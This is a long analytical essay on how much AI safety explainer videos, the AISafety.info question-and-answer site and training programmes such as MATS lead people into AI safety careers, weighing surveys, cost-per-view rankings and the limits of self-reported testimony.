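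According to Imperial College London's graduate profile *Francis Rhys Ward*, Ward finished a mathematics degree in 2018 and spent nine months travelling around Europe in a van. Some articles on alignment persuaded Ward that alignment was probably the most important and interesting problem to work on. Ward went on to a master's degree in AI and then a doctorate on deception and manipulation by AI systems. The profile is good evidence that free explanatory writing can change a career, though Ward does not name the articles and no longer agrees with their account of the risks.

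In another interview, a researcher called Josiah credited Daniel Herrmann, a graduate student in the philosophy of science at UC Irvine. Herrmann talked about alignment constantly because he found it interesting, and Josiah would not have taken the subject seriously without those conversations.

These accounts show that people reach the field without Miles, but they set only a loose upper limit on how many he influenced. If his videos had mattered to 6% of AI safety researchers, a random group of eleven would include nobody he had influenced about half the time. Even at 15%, this would happen about one time in six. The eleven were not a random group, and several had entered the field by 2018. The summaries are only a paragraph each, so they may not mention that someone watched Miles.

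The testimony in Miles's favour is mostly second-hand. Drew Spartz, who makes the AI Species channel, wrote that "a large chunk of people in AI safety" cite Miles as their entry point. Soroush Pour, introducing a podcast interview with Miles, called his work invaluable for inspiring the next generation of AI safety experts. Neither identifies any of these people. People who make media about AI do hear such stories, but from viewers who liked their work. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts a podcast called The Inside View, says quite a few people at MATS and AI safety organisations discovered the subject through his show. If the host of a niche podcast hears similar stories, a few stories about Miles cannot show how much more influence he has had.

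### Fifty people in San Francisco

In September 2025, while working with Chen on their ranking of AI safety channels, Abramovitch spent three days asking about 50 people some version of "Who is your favourite AI safety creator?" or "Which AI safety YouTubers do you watch?" All of them named Miles first. The next most common answers were Cognitive Revolution (an interview podcast) and AI in Context. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

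Three out of 50 is 6%. If Abramovitch had drawn the 50 at random, the true share would probably be between about 2% and 16%. Even 2% would be impressive for one person making videos.

But the sample was far from random. Abramovitch approached anyone who seemed friendly enough at Mox, a venue where Manifund was considering a fellowship for video creators, and at a social gathering called Taco Tuesday. The four people who answered by direct message were the only ones Abramovitch had picked out as working in AI safety. People who spend their evenings at such places in San Francisco are far more likely than most to know about AI safety, and probably more likely than researchers elsewhere to follow YouTubers who cover it. Abramovitch accepted that this introduced a bias.

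It is also unclear how many of the 50 worked in AI safety, since some presumably did other work. If only 20 did, the share among people in the field would be 15% rather than 6%. Abramovitch was also asking about YouTubers, not careers, so the three people mentioned their jobs without being asked, and others with similar histories may not have thought to.

The wording also differs between the ranking and the discussion afterwards. In the ranking, Chen and Abramovitch say that a few people had AI safety careers "at least partially due to his videos". In the discussion, Abramovitch said that three people worked in the field "because of" them. Only the first description fits Nadia, who also needed a call with an adviser. If all three were like her, the videos contributed to three careers but were not enough on their own for any of them.

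Respondents all named Miles when asked who came to mind. Their answers can show that he is famous among them, but not that he changed what they did. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast that many AI researchers follow, never came up, and people who were asked about him did not regard him as an AI safety YouTuber. Respondents were naming the person who best fitted that label.

### How the testimony enters the ranking

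Chen and Abramovitch calculate a channel's score like this:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Qa is the weight for the audience, Qf for how well the message gets across, and Qm for the funder's agreement with it. A Qa of 1 stands for a person picked at random from the world. Qm runs from -1, for the exact opposite of what the funder wants to say, to 1, for a perfect match.

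Abramovitch added Qa to the formula because of the testimony, giving Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4. When Trazzi quoted both figures to the pair, Abramovitch defended the 12 and said it had nearly been higher. Miles's Qf is 1 by definition, since his average video is the standard for everyone else's, and his Qm is also 1.

The pair estimated that Miles's own channel drew 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of about $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar before any weighting. The audience weight of 12 raises that to about 379. With the weight of 4 that Rational Animations received, it would be about 126. The pair's range for good channels is 150 to 300, so the difference in weight is enough to move Miles from just below that range to well above it.

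Miles then supplied better figures in a comment. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes of viewing on his channel, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos about AI, which the ranking had left out. He also doubted that he had received $1 million, since a search had turned up only about $300,000 in grants. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, at roughly $100,000 a year for ten years.

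| Inputs for Miles | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, audience weight 4 | 31.6 | 126 |
| Original estimate, audience weight 12 | 31.6 | 379 |
| Recorded viewing on his own channel, cost of $1 million, weight 12 | 46.4 | 557 |
| Computerphile added, cost of $1 million, weight 12 | 143.7 | 1,724 |
| Computerphile added, cost of $300,000, weight 12 | 479 | 5,747 |

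The last row is probably too generous. It omits Computerphile's spending on making and promoting the videos, and it treats the years when Miles funded himself as free. Leaving Computerphile out altogether is also hard to defend, because many of his viewers first saw him there. A reasonable person could choose any of the last three rows, whose scores differ by a factor of ten.

Without the quality weights, Miles does not stand out. Michael Dickens, a reader, used the pair's original data to rank ten channels and podcasts by views per dollar. Miles tied for seventh, at about seven views per dollar, compared with 217 for Trazzi's short videos on TikTok. Dickens's ranking is also flawed, since it counts a few seconds of scrolling as equal to half an hour of attention. But it shows how much of Miles's high position in the weighted ranking comes from judgements about his viewers and his message.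 The judgement about his viewers comes partly from those conversations in San Francisco.

A funder who cares about careers could ignore the minutes and divide the cost by the number of careers. If the three people Abramovitch met were the only ones who entered the field through Miles's channel, it would have cost about $333,000 for each. If 6% of the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in the field had come through him, that would be 66 careers at about $15,000 each. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and both give the videos full credit for the careers. Still, the range better reflects what the testimony can support than a score of 379, which could be mistaken for a measurement.

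### Trazzi's objections

Trazzi criticised the ranking in comments and then in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025). Trazzi had a stake in it, having scored badly for both podcasts and short videos. Abramovitch remarked that creators generally wanted whichever method of analysis improved their own numbers. That may be true, but Trazzi's objections are still good ones.

Trazzi argued that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who show their faces. Rational Animations is a team, so people don't remember it as a person. For about eight years, Trazzi said, Miles was almost the only individual who fit the phrase "AI safety YouTuber", so people asked about one would name him almost automatically. Trazzi therefore thought it excessive to weight Miles's audience three times as heavily as that of Rational Animations.

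Abramovitch answered that it was hard to overstate how consistently people had named Miles, even though his view counts gave no reason to expect this. Abramovitch took this, along with the three careers, as a sign that the weight should be much higher.

Both could be right, because they are discussing different things. Being early probably increased Miles's influence, since his first viewers could find few other videos. Trazzi's point matters more for deciding what to fund now, though, because a new channel can copy Miles's style but not his early start.

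Trazzi also suspected that Abramovitch had the inference backwards. Abramovitch had asked the sort of people the field wants to reach, found that they all knew Miles, and concluded that Miles's viewers must be that sort of people. But nearly everyone in a small field can watch a channel and still be a small part of its audience. If all 1,100 full-time equivalents had watched a video with 100,000 views, they would account for about 1% of those views.

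Abramovitch replied with a reason that did not depend on the poll. Many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, whose audience is largely young people who enjoy difficult technical problems in their spare time. Trading firms such as Jane Street pay heavily to advertise on mathematics channels to reach similar viewers. Abramovitch added that the average American would score about 7 on income alone, so a 12 for this audience was not excessive. This is a better argument for a high weight than anything people said at Taco Tuesday, but it would apply equally to any other channel with technically minded viewers, even one that few people thought of first.

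Trazzi's main complaint was that viewing time is a poor guide to whether viewers act. In May 2025 a little-known channel called Siliconversations released a video urging viewers to email their political representatives through a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views but, from what Trazzi heard from people at both organisations, produced far fewer emails. Siliconversations had made the email the whole point of its video and told viewers it would take 17 seconds.

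Trazzi therefore proposed replacing minutes with views multiplied by the share of views that led to the requested action. Later versions of the formula add weights for how neglected the type of video is and how original its content is. Another reader similarly compared counting viewer-minutes to judging a charity by how many mosquito nets it hands out rather than how many cases of malaria it prevents.

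Abramovitch agreed that the goal was action, such as a career change, a protest or a letter to the government, but thought that minutes watched were a fair stand-in. "When have you ever taken action due to a 0.1-1 min video?" Abramovitch asked, suggesting a comparison with a ten-minute video, a long podcast or a book. On this view, the value of each extra minute falls only slightly as a person watches more. Dickens had argued that it falls steeply, because the hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first.

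Abramovitch has the stronger case on careers. A viewer can send an email while a video is still playing, but Abramovitch thought a major career change often takes one to three years of engagement with effective altruist material. Trazzi conceded that judging videos by immediate action could be short-sighted for this reason, and described needing an interview, the written version and two videos to understand the details of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of very powerful AI. If Miles's viewers need similar repetition, his videos will often be one influence among several, and total viewing time does not measure how much they contributed.

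Trazzi also suggested an easy check. Miles had recently made a career advice video with a link to 80,000 Hours' advising service in the description, and 80,000 Hours could see whether more people visited the page after the video came out. The check would miss anyone who watched at 15 and applied for advice at 21, but it would at least measure what viewers did rather than what they remembered.

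## AISafety.info and other question-and-answer sites

The team behind AISafety.info, the question-and-answer site that Miles started, can see which pages visitors open and which links they follow, so it could run the kind of check Trazzi suggested on every visitor. However, the team has published little beyond a visitor count. The main published results of the EA Survey, Open Philanthropy's surveys and 80,000 Hours' user surveys include no figure for AISafety.info or any similar site, so they can't show whether these sites lead people to careers in AI safety.

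### From a question to a next step

The project was first called Stampy, after an imagined AI that cares only about collecting stamps. It grew out of Miles's Discord server, where volunteers wrote questions and answers on a wiki. The team also collected beginners' questions in monthly threads on the EA Forum, and invited people to ask even those they feared would sound stupid. The threads' introduction said that newcomers could watch a few of Miles's videos or read Wait But Why first, but didn't have to. The team evidently expected some people to have learned about the subject from another explainer before arriving.

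AISafety.info had 280 answers by October 2023, with hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. Visitors start with a few example questions. Clicking on one opens the answer and adds related questions to the page, and the answers link to further reading. The team's funding application on Manifund, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, also describes a chatbot for less common questions. The chatbot searches a database of alignment research and summarises what it finds, with citations.

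The AISafety.info team wanted one link that would suit anyone, including complete beginners, sceptics with an objection and people looking for a research project. *What is this site about?* says the site's purpose is to inform people about the risk of extinction, not to promote a particular policy. The site's answers to objections are most relevant to the second of the four stages of entry, taking the risk seriously. Its links to research and other projects are meant to help with the third, deciding to work on it.

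A preview of a redesigned AISafety.info has a section on how to help, with two testimonials about donating. Søren Elverlin describes funding several small AI safety projects. Robin Green, who had a full-time job and no expertise in the subject, describes giving through the Long-Term Future Fund. Neither Elverlin nor Green credits the site with anything.

### Visitors and their feedback

Shortly before the launch, Rachel Weinberg commented on the funding application, asking how many people used the site, how long they stayed, who they were and how it helped them. Steven Kaas, who led the team of editors, replied that the site had had 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days, but that this was weak evidence about the longer term. In 2023, another reader asked how many people visited each month and how many wanted to get involved as a result. The team answered only the first question, giving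 a figure of about 20,000 a month across all the site's web addresses.

A funder could learn only a little from both figures about the first stage, hearing of AI risk. Some visitors will have come straight from one of Miles's videos, and others will have left almost immediately. The figures also predate the team's main efforts to promote the site. Kaas expected to follow the launch post with a video for Miles's YouTube audience, which could have changed how many people visited and what kind.

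The team does not seem to have published how many questions people ask the chatbot, or how often they click through to a course or a job. It may have other useful records, because the site's software can count how often readers mark an answer as helpful and can add new questions to a list, according to StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the page for the site's code. The counts would give some idea of which explanations satisfy people. The list could show whether visitors mostly ask what alignment is or how to start working on it. Asking how to start would be a sign that someone had reached the third stage.

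The most detailed public feedback comes from comments on the launch post. One reader, who was not an AI expert, tried to read the introduction as a beginner would. The introduction began by saying that AI systems were growing more capable, without saying at what. The reader thought it would probably have lost anyone who didn't understand the basics of AI by the time it mentioned human extinction. Another reader liked the content but found the layout confusing, because opened questions piled up on the page and it was hard to tell which had led to which. This reader said the design discouraged people from working through a whole topic.

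If ordinary visitors had the same trouble, many would have left before they were convinced of anything. But the two readers were answering the team's request for criticism on LessWrong, and a team member agreed with much of what they said. Their comments are more useful for improving the 2023 version than for judging what the site did for newcomers.

### What funders have said

The funding application lists about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a funder of work on existential risk, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Both grants paid for people to write and edit answers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, record the second grant as $54,962 to Miles in March 2023. Their table of grants doesn't explain why the fund made it.

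The same report does explain a grant of $23,544 to AXRP, a podcast in which researchers discuss their work on AI risk. The applicant supplied survey results on how people rated the podcast compared with other alignment resources. Bergal was already fairly sure the grant was a good idea, so did not look at them closely. Audience data for an explanatory project may therefore have little effect on a funder's decision, even when the funder has it.

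*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* thanks the other funder, Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, for paying for the first group of writers. On the donation page of Stampy's AI Safety Info, a donor called Richard Schwall, presumably the same person, says that Miles's videos are important for raising awareness and that the site "looks promising, also". He is encouraging a project at an early stage and does not mention any results.

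In its application, the team described two ways the project could fail. The site might not attract enough people to justify its cost, or it might convince readers that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that it is hard to align. Those readers might go into ordinary AI research, as Ondrej Bajgar did after reading Urban's essay, and visitor numbers would not show this.

The project later ran short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info, says that the project is "about to die" and has cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000. The appeal asked for $40,000 and had raised $395 by May 2026. The team was still publishing that year. The Alignment Research Feed lists a new answer from 26 February on representation theorems, which concern the mathematics of preferences. Few people will first hear about AI risk from a page like that, though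 it might help a student who is already reading research papers.

Donors had little to judge the site by, so the failed appeal is not good evidence that it had no effect. At $12,000 a month and 15,000 visitors, each visitor would cost about 80 cents, although the two figures come from different times. The published figures are compatible with a cost of $8,000 per career, if one visitor in 10,000 took up AI safety work because of the site, or $160,000, if one in 200,000 did.

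### The people who write the answers

The site may also have influenced the people who wrote for it. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* describes a trial in which four students from an effective altruism group in Norway wrote answers for the wiki for three hours a week over six weeks. All were very new to AI. They reported that writing for a real audience was more engaging than other ways of learning about alignment, and that they put more effort into it as a result.

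This is evidence about the second stage at most, and it comes from four people who had already joined an effective altruism group. Each spent about 18 hours on the subject, probably far more than most visitors do. The paid writers spent much longer, since their fellowships offered three months of full-time work at $2,500 a month. The team also hoped writing answers would be a way into research.

In a survey, a writer who later became a researcher would probably name Miles, the Discord server or the fellowship rather than the website. Each group has only five to ten people, so the team could ask every former fellow what they did next. This would be a cheap place for a funder interested in careers to start, though people who apply to spend three months writing about AI safety may already intend to work on it.

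### Why a useful site might go unnamed

Most of the large surveys were too early to show much about AISafety.info. Open Philanthropy's 2023 results mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, before the site launched. The 2024 EA Survey is recent enough, but it covers how people found effective altruism, not AI safety.

The surveys' answer categories are another obstacle. In the EA Survey, a respondent who wanted to credit AISafety.info might have ticked the category for books, articles and blog posts, or written the name under "Other". Apart Research's questionnaire was specifically about AI safety, but the list of media in its early version did not include question-and-answer sites. Readers of the results could not have known if a respondent had counted an answer on the site as an article.

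AISafety.info is small enough that it could work well and still not appear in the results of Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours' website had about 550,000 visits a month in 2024, roughly 37 times AISafety.info's 15,000 visitors, and 66 people named 80,000 Hours in the survey. If AISafety.info had been just as influential for its size, about two people would have named it, fewer than named any source in the published table. The comparison is rough, because one visitor can make several visits and 80,000 Hours also advises people individually.

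People may also forget that they used AISafety.info. Suppose that in 2023 Nadia is preparing for her reading group and wonders why nobody could just switch off a dangerous AI. She searches for the question online, reads an answer on the site for three minutes and finds it convincing. Two years later she remembers the reading group, and perhaps the argument, but not where she read it.

General-purpose chatbots make this more likely. Nadia could now ask a chatbot her question and get an answer based partly on AISafety.info without opening the site. She would then have no reason to name it, and the team would not count her as a visitor.

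### Evidence that hardly anyone needs it

A simpler explanation for the site's absence from people's accounts is that few people use it on the way to a career. Curious readers may look up an objection, be satisfied with the answer and go no further. People serious enough to change career will probably also take a course, read papers and talk to researchers, and would meet the same arguments there, so the site might save them some time without affecting what they do.

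The survey results fit both explanations, but some other records would not:

| Record | If the site matters but people forget it | If few people pass through it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from the site to courses, career advice and job listings | A steady flow | Very few |
| Course applications that log the page an applicant came from | Some come from the site but name another source | Hardly any come from the site |
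| AI safety workers' answers when asked whether they used the site before entering the field | Many say yes, though few name it unprompted | Few say yes |

The third record should leave out people who entered the field before the site launched. Some of the others will say yes because the name sounds familiar, and asking what they looked up there would help catch this. Even a true yes would not show that the site led someone into AI safety, since people who had already decided on the career might well have used it.

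Clicks have a similar weakness, because people who have already made up their minds also click on links to courses. Knowing what visitors read first would be more informative. If many people arrived from a search for an objection, read several answers and then opened a course page, it would be reasonable to think the site had helped persuade them. If nearly everyone who opened a course page had gone straight to the section on how to help, the site would mostly be helping people find courses after something else had convinced them.

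## Following viewers and applicants forward from 2025

Counting clicks from AISafety.info to a course would follow the site's visitors forward. Almost all the other evidence comes from people in or near the field looking back, which leaves out everyone who watched the same videos and went no further. Starting with the audience includes those people and lets a funder calculate a conversion rate, the share of people at one step who go on to the next.

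Such records tend to miss people who take a long time to get a job. Nadia watched Miles's videos in 2021 and got her job in 2025. Anyone who had followed his viewers for a year would have recorded that she watched a dozen videos and did nothing more. If she later found 80,000 Hours through a search engine, its records would list the search as the source.

The audience of AI in Context should be easier to follow than most, because 80,000 Hours also has a website, newsletter, advisers and job board. Its records could cover a viewer's whole path from a first film to a new job.

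### What two films cost

The channel opened on 9 July 2025 with *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a 34-minute film based on *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours had expected it to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The second film came out on 2 October and covered the episode in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself MechaHitler. In a retrospective published that Christmas Eve, 80,000 Hours gave these figures:

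| | First film | Second film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | assumed to be the same |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Staff time makes up roughly two-thirds of each total, which implies that 80,000 Hours valued it at about $240 an hour. On direct costs alone, an hour of viewing cost about 4 cents for the first film and 15 cents for the second.

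The figures are slightly inconsistent. Dividing $174,000 by 419,000 hours gives 42 cents an hour rather than 39. A reader estimated that the average viewing lasted about 10 minutes for the first film and 13.5 for the second, based on the share of each film that people watched. Dividing hours by views gives a little over nine minutes for both, so it is unclear whether the second film held people's attention for longer.

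These discrepancies are tiny compared with the uncertainty about what an hour of viewing is worth. 80,000 Hours thinks its viewers are less likely than its website's readers to be the people it wants to reach, and probably pay less attention, but are also less likely to have found it some other way. It says an hour of video could reasonably be worth anything from a three-hundredth to a third of an hour of reading the site. Across that range, the first film was worth from about 3% of all the reading people did on the site in 2024 to about three times as much as all of it.

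80,000 Hours says that even the lowest value would put the cost towards the cheaper end of the programmes it considers worthwhile. At that value, the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost about $33 for the first film and $117 for the second. A reader of 80,000 Hours' latest multi-year review divided the organisation's whole 2024 budget by the hours people spent on its content and got $18 an hour. The budget also paid for advising and the job board, whose hours are not in the total, so the content alone must have cost less than $18 an hour. Either film could be a cheap or a rather expensive way to reach people, depending on the value of an hour.

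The subject probably accounts for some of the first film's success. A BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* was also an unusual hit, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna did about eight times as well as that channel's average. Some of the film's viewers would probably have come across the scenario anyway, which reduces the film's counterfactual influence.

### Where the published record stops

Subscribing to the channel is the last step for which 80,000 Hours has published a figure for each film.

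| Step after watching | Published figures |
|---|---|
| Subscribing to the channel | About 197,000 after the first film (2.2% of views) and 50,000 after the second (1.9%) |
| Visiting the 80,000 Hours website | Total visits only |
| Joining the newsletter | Total subscribers only |
| Applying for advice | Yearly totals, not divided by source |
| Enrolling on a course | None for viewers |
| Changing jobs | Placements by other programmes, not linked to viewers |

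The percentages are calculated from views because the number of unique viewers is not public. Some people watched more than once, so the share of viewers who subscribed is probably a little higher.

Each new channel subscriber cost about 81 cents for the first film and $3.50 for the second. In 2022, 80,000 Hours spent about $18 on marketing for each additional newsletter subscriber. But subscribing to a channel takes one click and mostly leads YouTube to recommend more videos, whereas newsletter subscribers provide an email address and receive careers advice.

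The totals for later steps reveal little about the films' effect. In the half-year when both films came out, visits to the website fell and the newsletter grew more slowly. 80,000 Hours attributes this mainly to its decision to spend less on marketing aimed at gaining newsletter subscribers. If one view in a hundred had led to a visit, the films would have added about 116,000 visits. The site had 6.6 million visits in 2024, so a larger fall from other causes could easily hide an increase of that size.

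Applications for advice would be more informative, because there are fewer of them and they take more effort. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications in 2024, up from 909 in 2020. If one view in 10,000 had led to an application, the two films would have produced about 1,160, an eighth of the 2024 total. 80,000 Hours could detect such an effect by asking applicants what prompted them to apply. It may already ask, but it has not published the answers.

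Even then, it would have to separate new people from its existing audience. It announced the first film in its newsletter, which went to about 500,000 people. Someone who had read the newsletter for three years and applied after watching the film would look like a success for the video programme, although the film might only have reminded them to apply.

Job changes usually lag by about two years, so many of the people who first heard of 80,000 Hours from the July 2025 film are unlikely to change jobs before mid-2027. To match the lower of the two figures for Miles, $15,000 per career, the first film would need to lead to about 11 careers, or one for every 800,000 views.

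### When comments and records disagree

The second film is a small test of how well people's accounts match the figures. Hank Green, a well-known science YouTuber, urged followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would recommend it to everyone. Many commenters then said they had subscribed because of him, but 80,000 Hours saw no noticeable increase in views or obvious bump in subscriptions.

It still guessed that Green had helped with subscriptions, because so many people mentioned it. That may be right, since a few thousand extra subscribers spread over several weeks would be hard to spot by eye. Or people who came from Green may have been much more likely to comment than people to whom YouTube had recommended the film. A survey of subscribers could have made Green look like a major source even though no effect was obvious from the graph.

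The video team has a more reliable method for some questions. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of versions of each film's thumbnail (the small picture viewers see before clicking), most of them after launch. YouTube shows different versions to different people and measures which does best. These are proper experiments, and 80,000 Hours considers them crucial to the first film's success. But they measure whether people start watching, the step the team already knew most about.

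### What the films are meant to achieve

80,000 Hours wants the video programme to cause career changes, raise the status of relevant ideas and motivate people to act. Each aim would need a different measure, and a film could easily do well on one and badly on another.

A reader who works at Animal Charity Evaluators asked which goal the team was evaluating the films against. If the goal was awareness, the reader thought the published figures were fine. If it was public discussion, the team could ask viewers to share their worries in the comments. If it was political pressure, the films would need to prepare people to contact their representatives. The reader asked because supporters of animal welfare documentaries often call for more of them based on personal experience, without clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals.

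Chana Messinger, who heads the video team, replied that the reader was basically right and that the team had no end metric, so it did not know how much impact it was having. She called this the team's biggest open question. According to the retrospective, the team also wants viewers to do something with what they have learned but is not sure what. This makes a conversion rate hard to define, because a film that asks for nothing in particular has no obvious next step to count. A film with a specific request can be judged by the response, such as course applications or, for Siliconversations' video, emails.

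Before the second film came out, Messinger described the work as "product validation", meaning that the team was finding out whether it could make good videos at all. That is a sensible first step for a new channel, and two films with millions of views each largely settled the question. But the team was not yet concentrating on reaching a particular audience, so these films are a poor guide to what a channel aimed at, say, computer science students could do for recruitment.

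The retrospective also includes feedback on quality. Two people on the messaging system at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety work in Berkeley, said they would recommend the first film to a friend who would read or watch only one thing about AI risk. Matt Reardon criticised the same film for not making an argument, though he thought the second did better. If he is right, the first film may be better at introducing people to the danger than at giving doubters a reason to believe in it. People who already work on the problem did not need convincing, so their praise does not show whether the film persuades doubters.

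Messinger hoped to have a clearer idea of the end metric within one or two quarters and to share it. When 80,000 Hours advertised for new staff in May 2026, it reported more than 10 million views for the first film, more than 3 million for the second, and a Webby award. It does not seem to have published anything since then about what viewers did next. In August 2026, De Santis listed "evaluating episode impact" among the projects for a possible new hire on the podcast team, so 80,000 Hours was apparently still looking for someone to do similar work there.

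### How applicants heard of a training programme

Training programmes can follow applicants more easily than channels can follow viewers, because applicants give their names and fill in a form. If the form asks how they found the programme, the programme can later compare the answers of admitted applicants with those of the rest.

But it usually asks some version of "How did you hear about this course?" Nadia found her research fellowship on the 80,000 Hours job board, so she would give that answer even if she had never watched a video. The question helps a programme decide where to advertise, but it covers the last step before applying, not how she first came across AI risk.

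The clearest published example comes from MATS, a research training programme, which asked people who filled in its summer 2023 interest form how they had heard of it. MATS published a chart of the 381 responses and concluded that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. It had advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and on the job boards of 80,000 Hours and AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Most people who saw those advertisements would already have had some connection to the field, so the responses partly reflect where MATS advertised.

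MATS accepted 69 of the 461 people who applied that summer, so at least four-fifths of the 381 people who answered the question did not get in. The chart describes people who were interested in MATS, and the sources for the 69 scholars might look quite different.

Miles also advertised the programme that year, on YouTube and TikTok. While applications were still open, MATS wrote that it had not seen a massive influx of applicants as a result. This is one of the few published observations of what happened when an explainer channel sent its audience to a specific next step. It is not very encouraging, but MATS was an unusually difficult next step. For the following round, it told applicants that its ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level and already knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed an introductory course. A viewer who had only recently started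 to worry about AI might well have decided to take the course first.

Since then, MATS has become much more competitive:

| Round | Applicants | Accepted or offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 (15%) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 (15%) |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 (5.7%) |

Much of this increase in competition came before the video channel AI in Context opened in July 2025. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and applicants for that last summer had almost certainly applied before the channel opened. The channel may have added to the competition since then.

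MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2026 applicants through the selection process. Of the 2,203 who applied, 1,991 passed a first check by an AI model and 804 then applied to particular mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers. The analysis divides people by the kind of research they wanted to do, but not by how they heard of MATS or of AI risk.

Breaking down applicants and admitted people by source would show why the two groups should be counted separately. Suppose that 220 of the applicants had first taken AI risk seriously because of a video, and that six of them received offers. Video would then account for 10% of applicants but only about 5% of offers. The share of applicants would be better evidence that videos make people want to join the field, while the share of offers would be closer to measuring how many get the chance.

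Returning applicants also make answers to "How did you hear about us?" harder to interpret. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 people, about 26% of the 2026 applicants, had applied before. They might name the source from their first attempt, mention the email that announced the new round, or write "I applied last year".

MATS asks scholars what they would have done without the programme, something most explainer channels have not tried. In summer 2023, half said they might have spent the time on independent research and 46% said they might have studied independently; respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 17 who answered an optional question, nine said their time would have been somewhat less useful without MATS and eight said much less useful. Many of these scholars seem to have been committed to research before they arrived, so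 a question about MATS would not identify what first persuaded them.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, is probably a better place to look for the influence of explainer media because its students are at an earlier stage of entering the field. It does not seem to have published a breakdown of how its applicants or admitted students heard about its courses or about AI risk.

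AI Safety Camp, where participants work together on a research project, mostly publishes what they did afterwards, including the jobs they took and the organisations they helped to found, such as BlueDot. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it said that several former participants had described the camp as how they got started in AI safety. Someone who had watched Miles for three years before applying could say the same, since "getting started" can easily mean doing a first project. The camp also commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to survey and interview former participants. That could provide better evidence of the camp's own influence, but it would still leave out people who never applied.

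A programme could learn much more by asking applicants where they first heard of AI risk and what made them take it seriously. MATS (2026) has already combined data from five rounds of applications with mentors' evaluations, a survey of former participants and a record of their publications. Adding those two answers would show whether people who named a video were more or less likely than others to be admitted, and what they did in the following years. Applicants who were persuaded by an animated video may name a research paper instead if they think the answer could affect their admission, so it would be better to ask after offers have gone out, and to include the people who were turned down.

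## How sampling, memory and missing comparisons limit the evidence

Even if MATS added those two questions to its forms, the results would depend partly on how its staff counted the answers. For example, Leaf runs courses for altruistic British teenagers, and in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) its organiser sorted the answers of 63 people aged 15 to 18 who said they already knew the term "effective altruism". When only one source was counted per person, whichever came first or seemed most important, YouTube or a TED talk accounted for 5%. Counting every source mentioned, however briefly, raised the figure to 13%.

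Both counts are reasonable, but one makes video look more than twice as common as the other. Most of the surveys differ in far more than how they count.

| Survey | Population | Recruitment | Question | First contact | Video's showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 people in or around EA | Open link, shared by EA organisations | Where they first heard of EA (one answer from a list) | Any year up to 2024 | About 1.8%, without TED talks |
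| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 people doing or considering longtermist work | Invitation, on advisers' advice | What had raised their expected impact (free text and a list) | 2015 on average | No channel among the ten leading sources |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 329 people working on global catastrophic risks, or fairly likely to | Ad hoc, partly through field-building groups | Four main influences on their career path (free text) | Not published; influences mostly from 2020 to 2022 | No channel in the published table |
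| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Its own users, whatever their cause | Newsletter, podcast and personal emails | Most influential EA resource for their career | Not published | No separate figure |
| AI Safety Support, 2021 | People interested in AI safety | Widely shared link, including by Miles | What they needed next | Not published | About half came through Miles |
| Abramovitch, 2025 | About 50 people, mostly at two San Francisco gatherings | Approached in person | Favourite AI safety creator | Not asked | Three credited Miles with their jobs |
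| Leaf, 2023 | 63 British teenagers offered a place | Consent form | How they had heard of or explored EA (free text) | Recent, given their age | 5% or 13%, with TED talks |

Much of the variation in the last column could come from survey design alone. Leaf's figure is 5% and the EA Survey's is 1.8%, but Leaf put TED talks and YouTube in one category. In the EA Survey, about 2% of the less engaged respondents and 3% of the highly engaged ones first heard of the movement from a TED talk, and adding them to the other videos gives 4% or 5%. Leaf's 5% also represents only three teenagers. A commenter who works on the EA Survey pointed out that even seven out of 63 would be compatible with about 5% to 21% in a larger population.

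How respondents were recruited matters even more. The figure of half in AI Safety Support's survey would have been much lower if Miles had not shared the form. When the EA Survey excluded some respondents as a check, the share who first heard of EA through one blog fell by nearly half, which gives some idea of how large such effects can be.

Video probably did poorly in 2020 partly because Open Philanthropy's respondents had first come into contact with the field early. The weighted scores further favoured older influences, because people who had been in the field longer tended to receive higher weights, having had more time to do something impressive.

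In one of its user surveys, 80,000 Hours noticed that many people had skipped the first-contact question, possibly because of a fault in the form.

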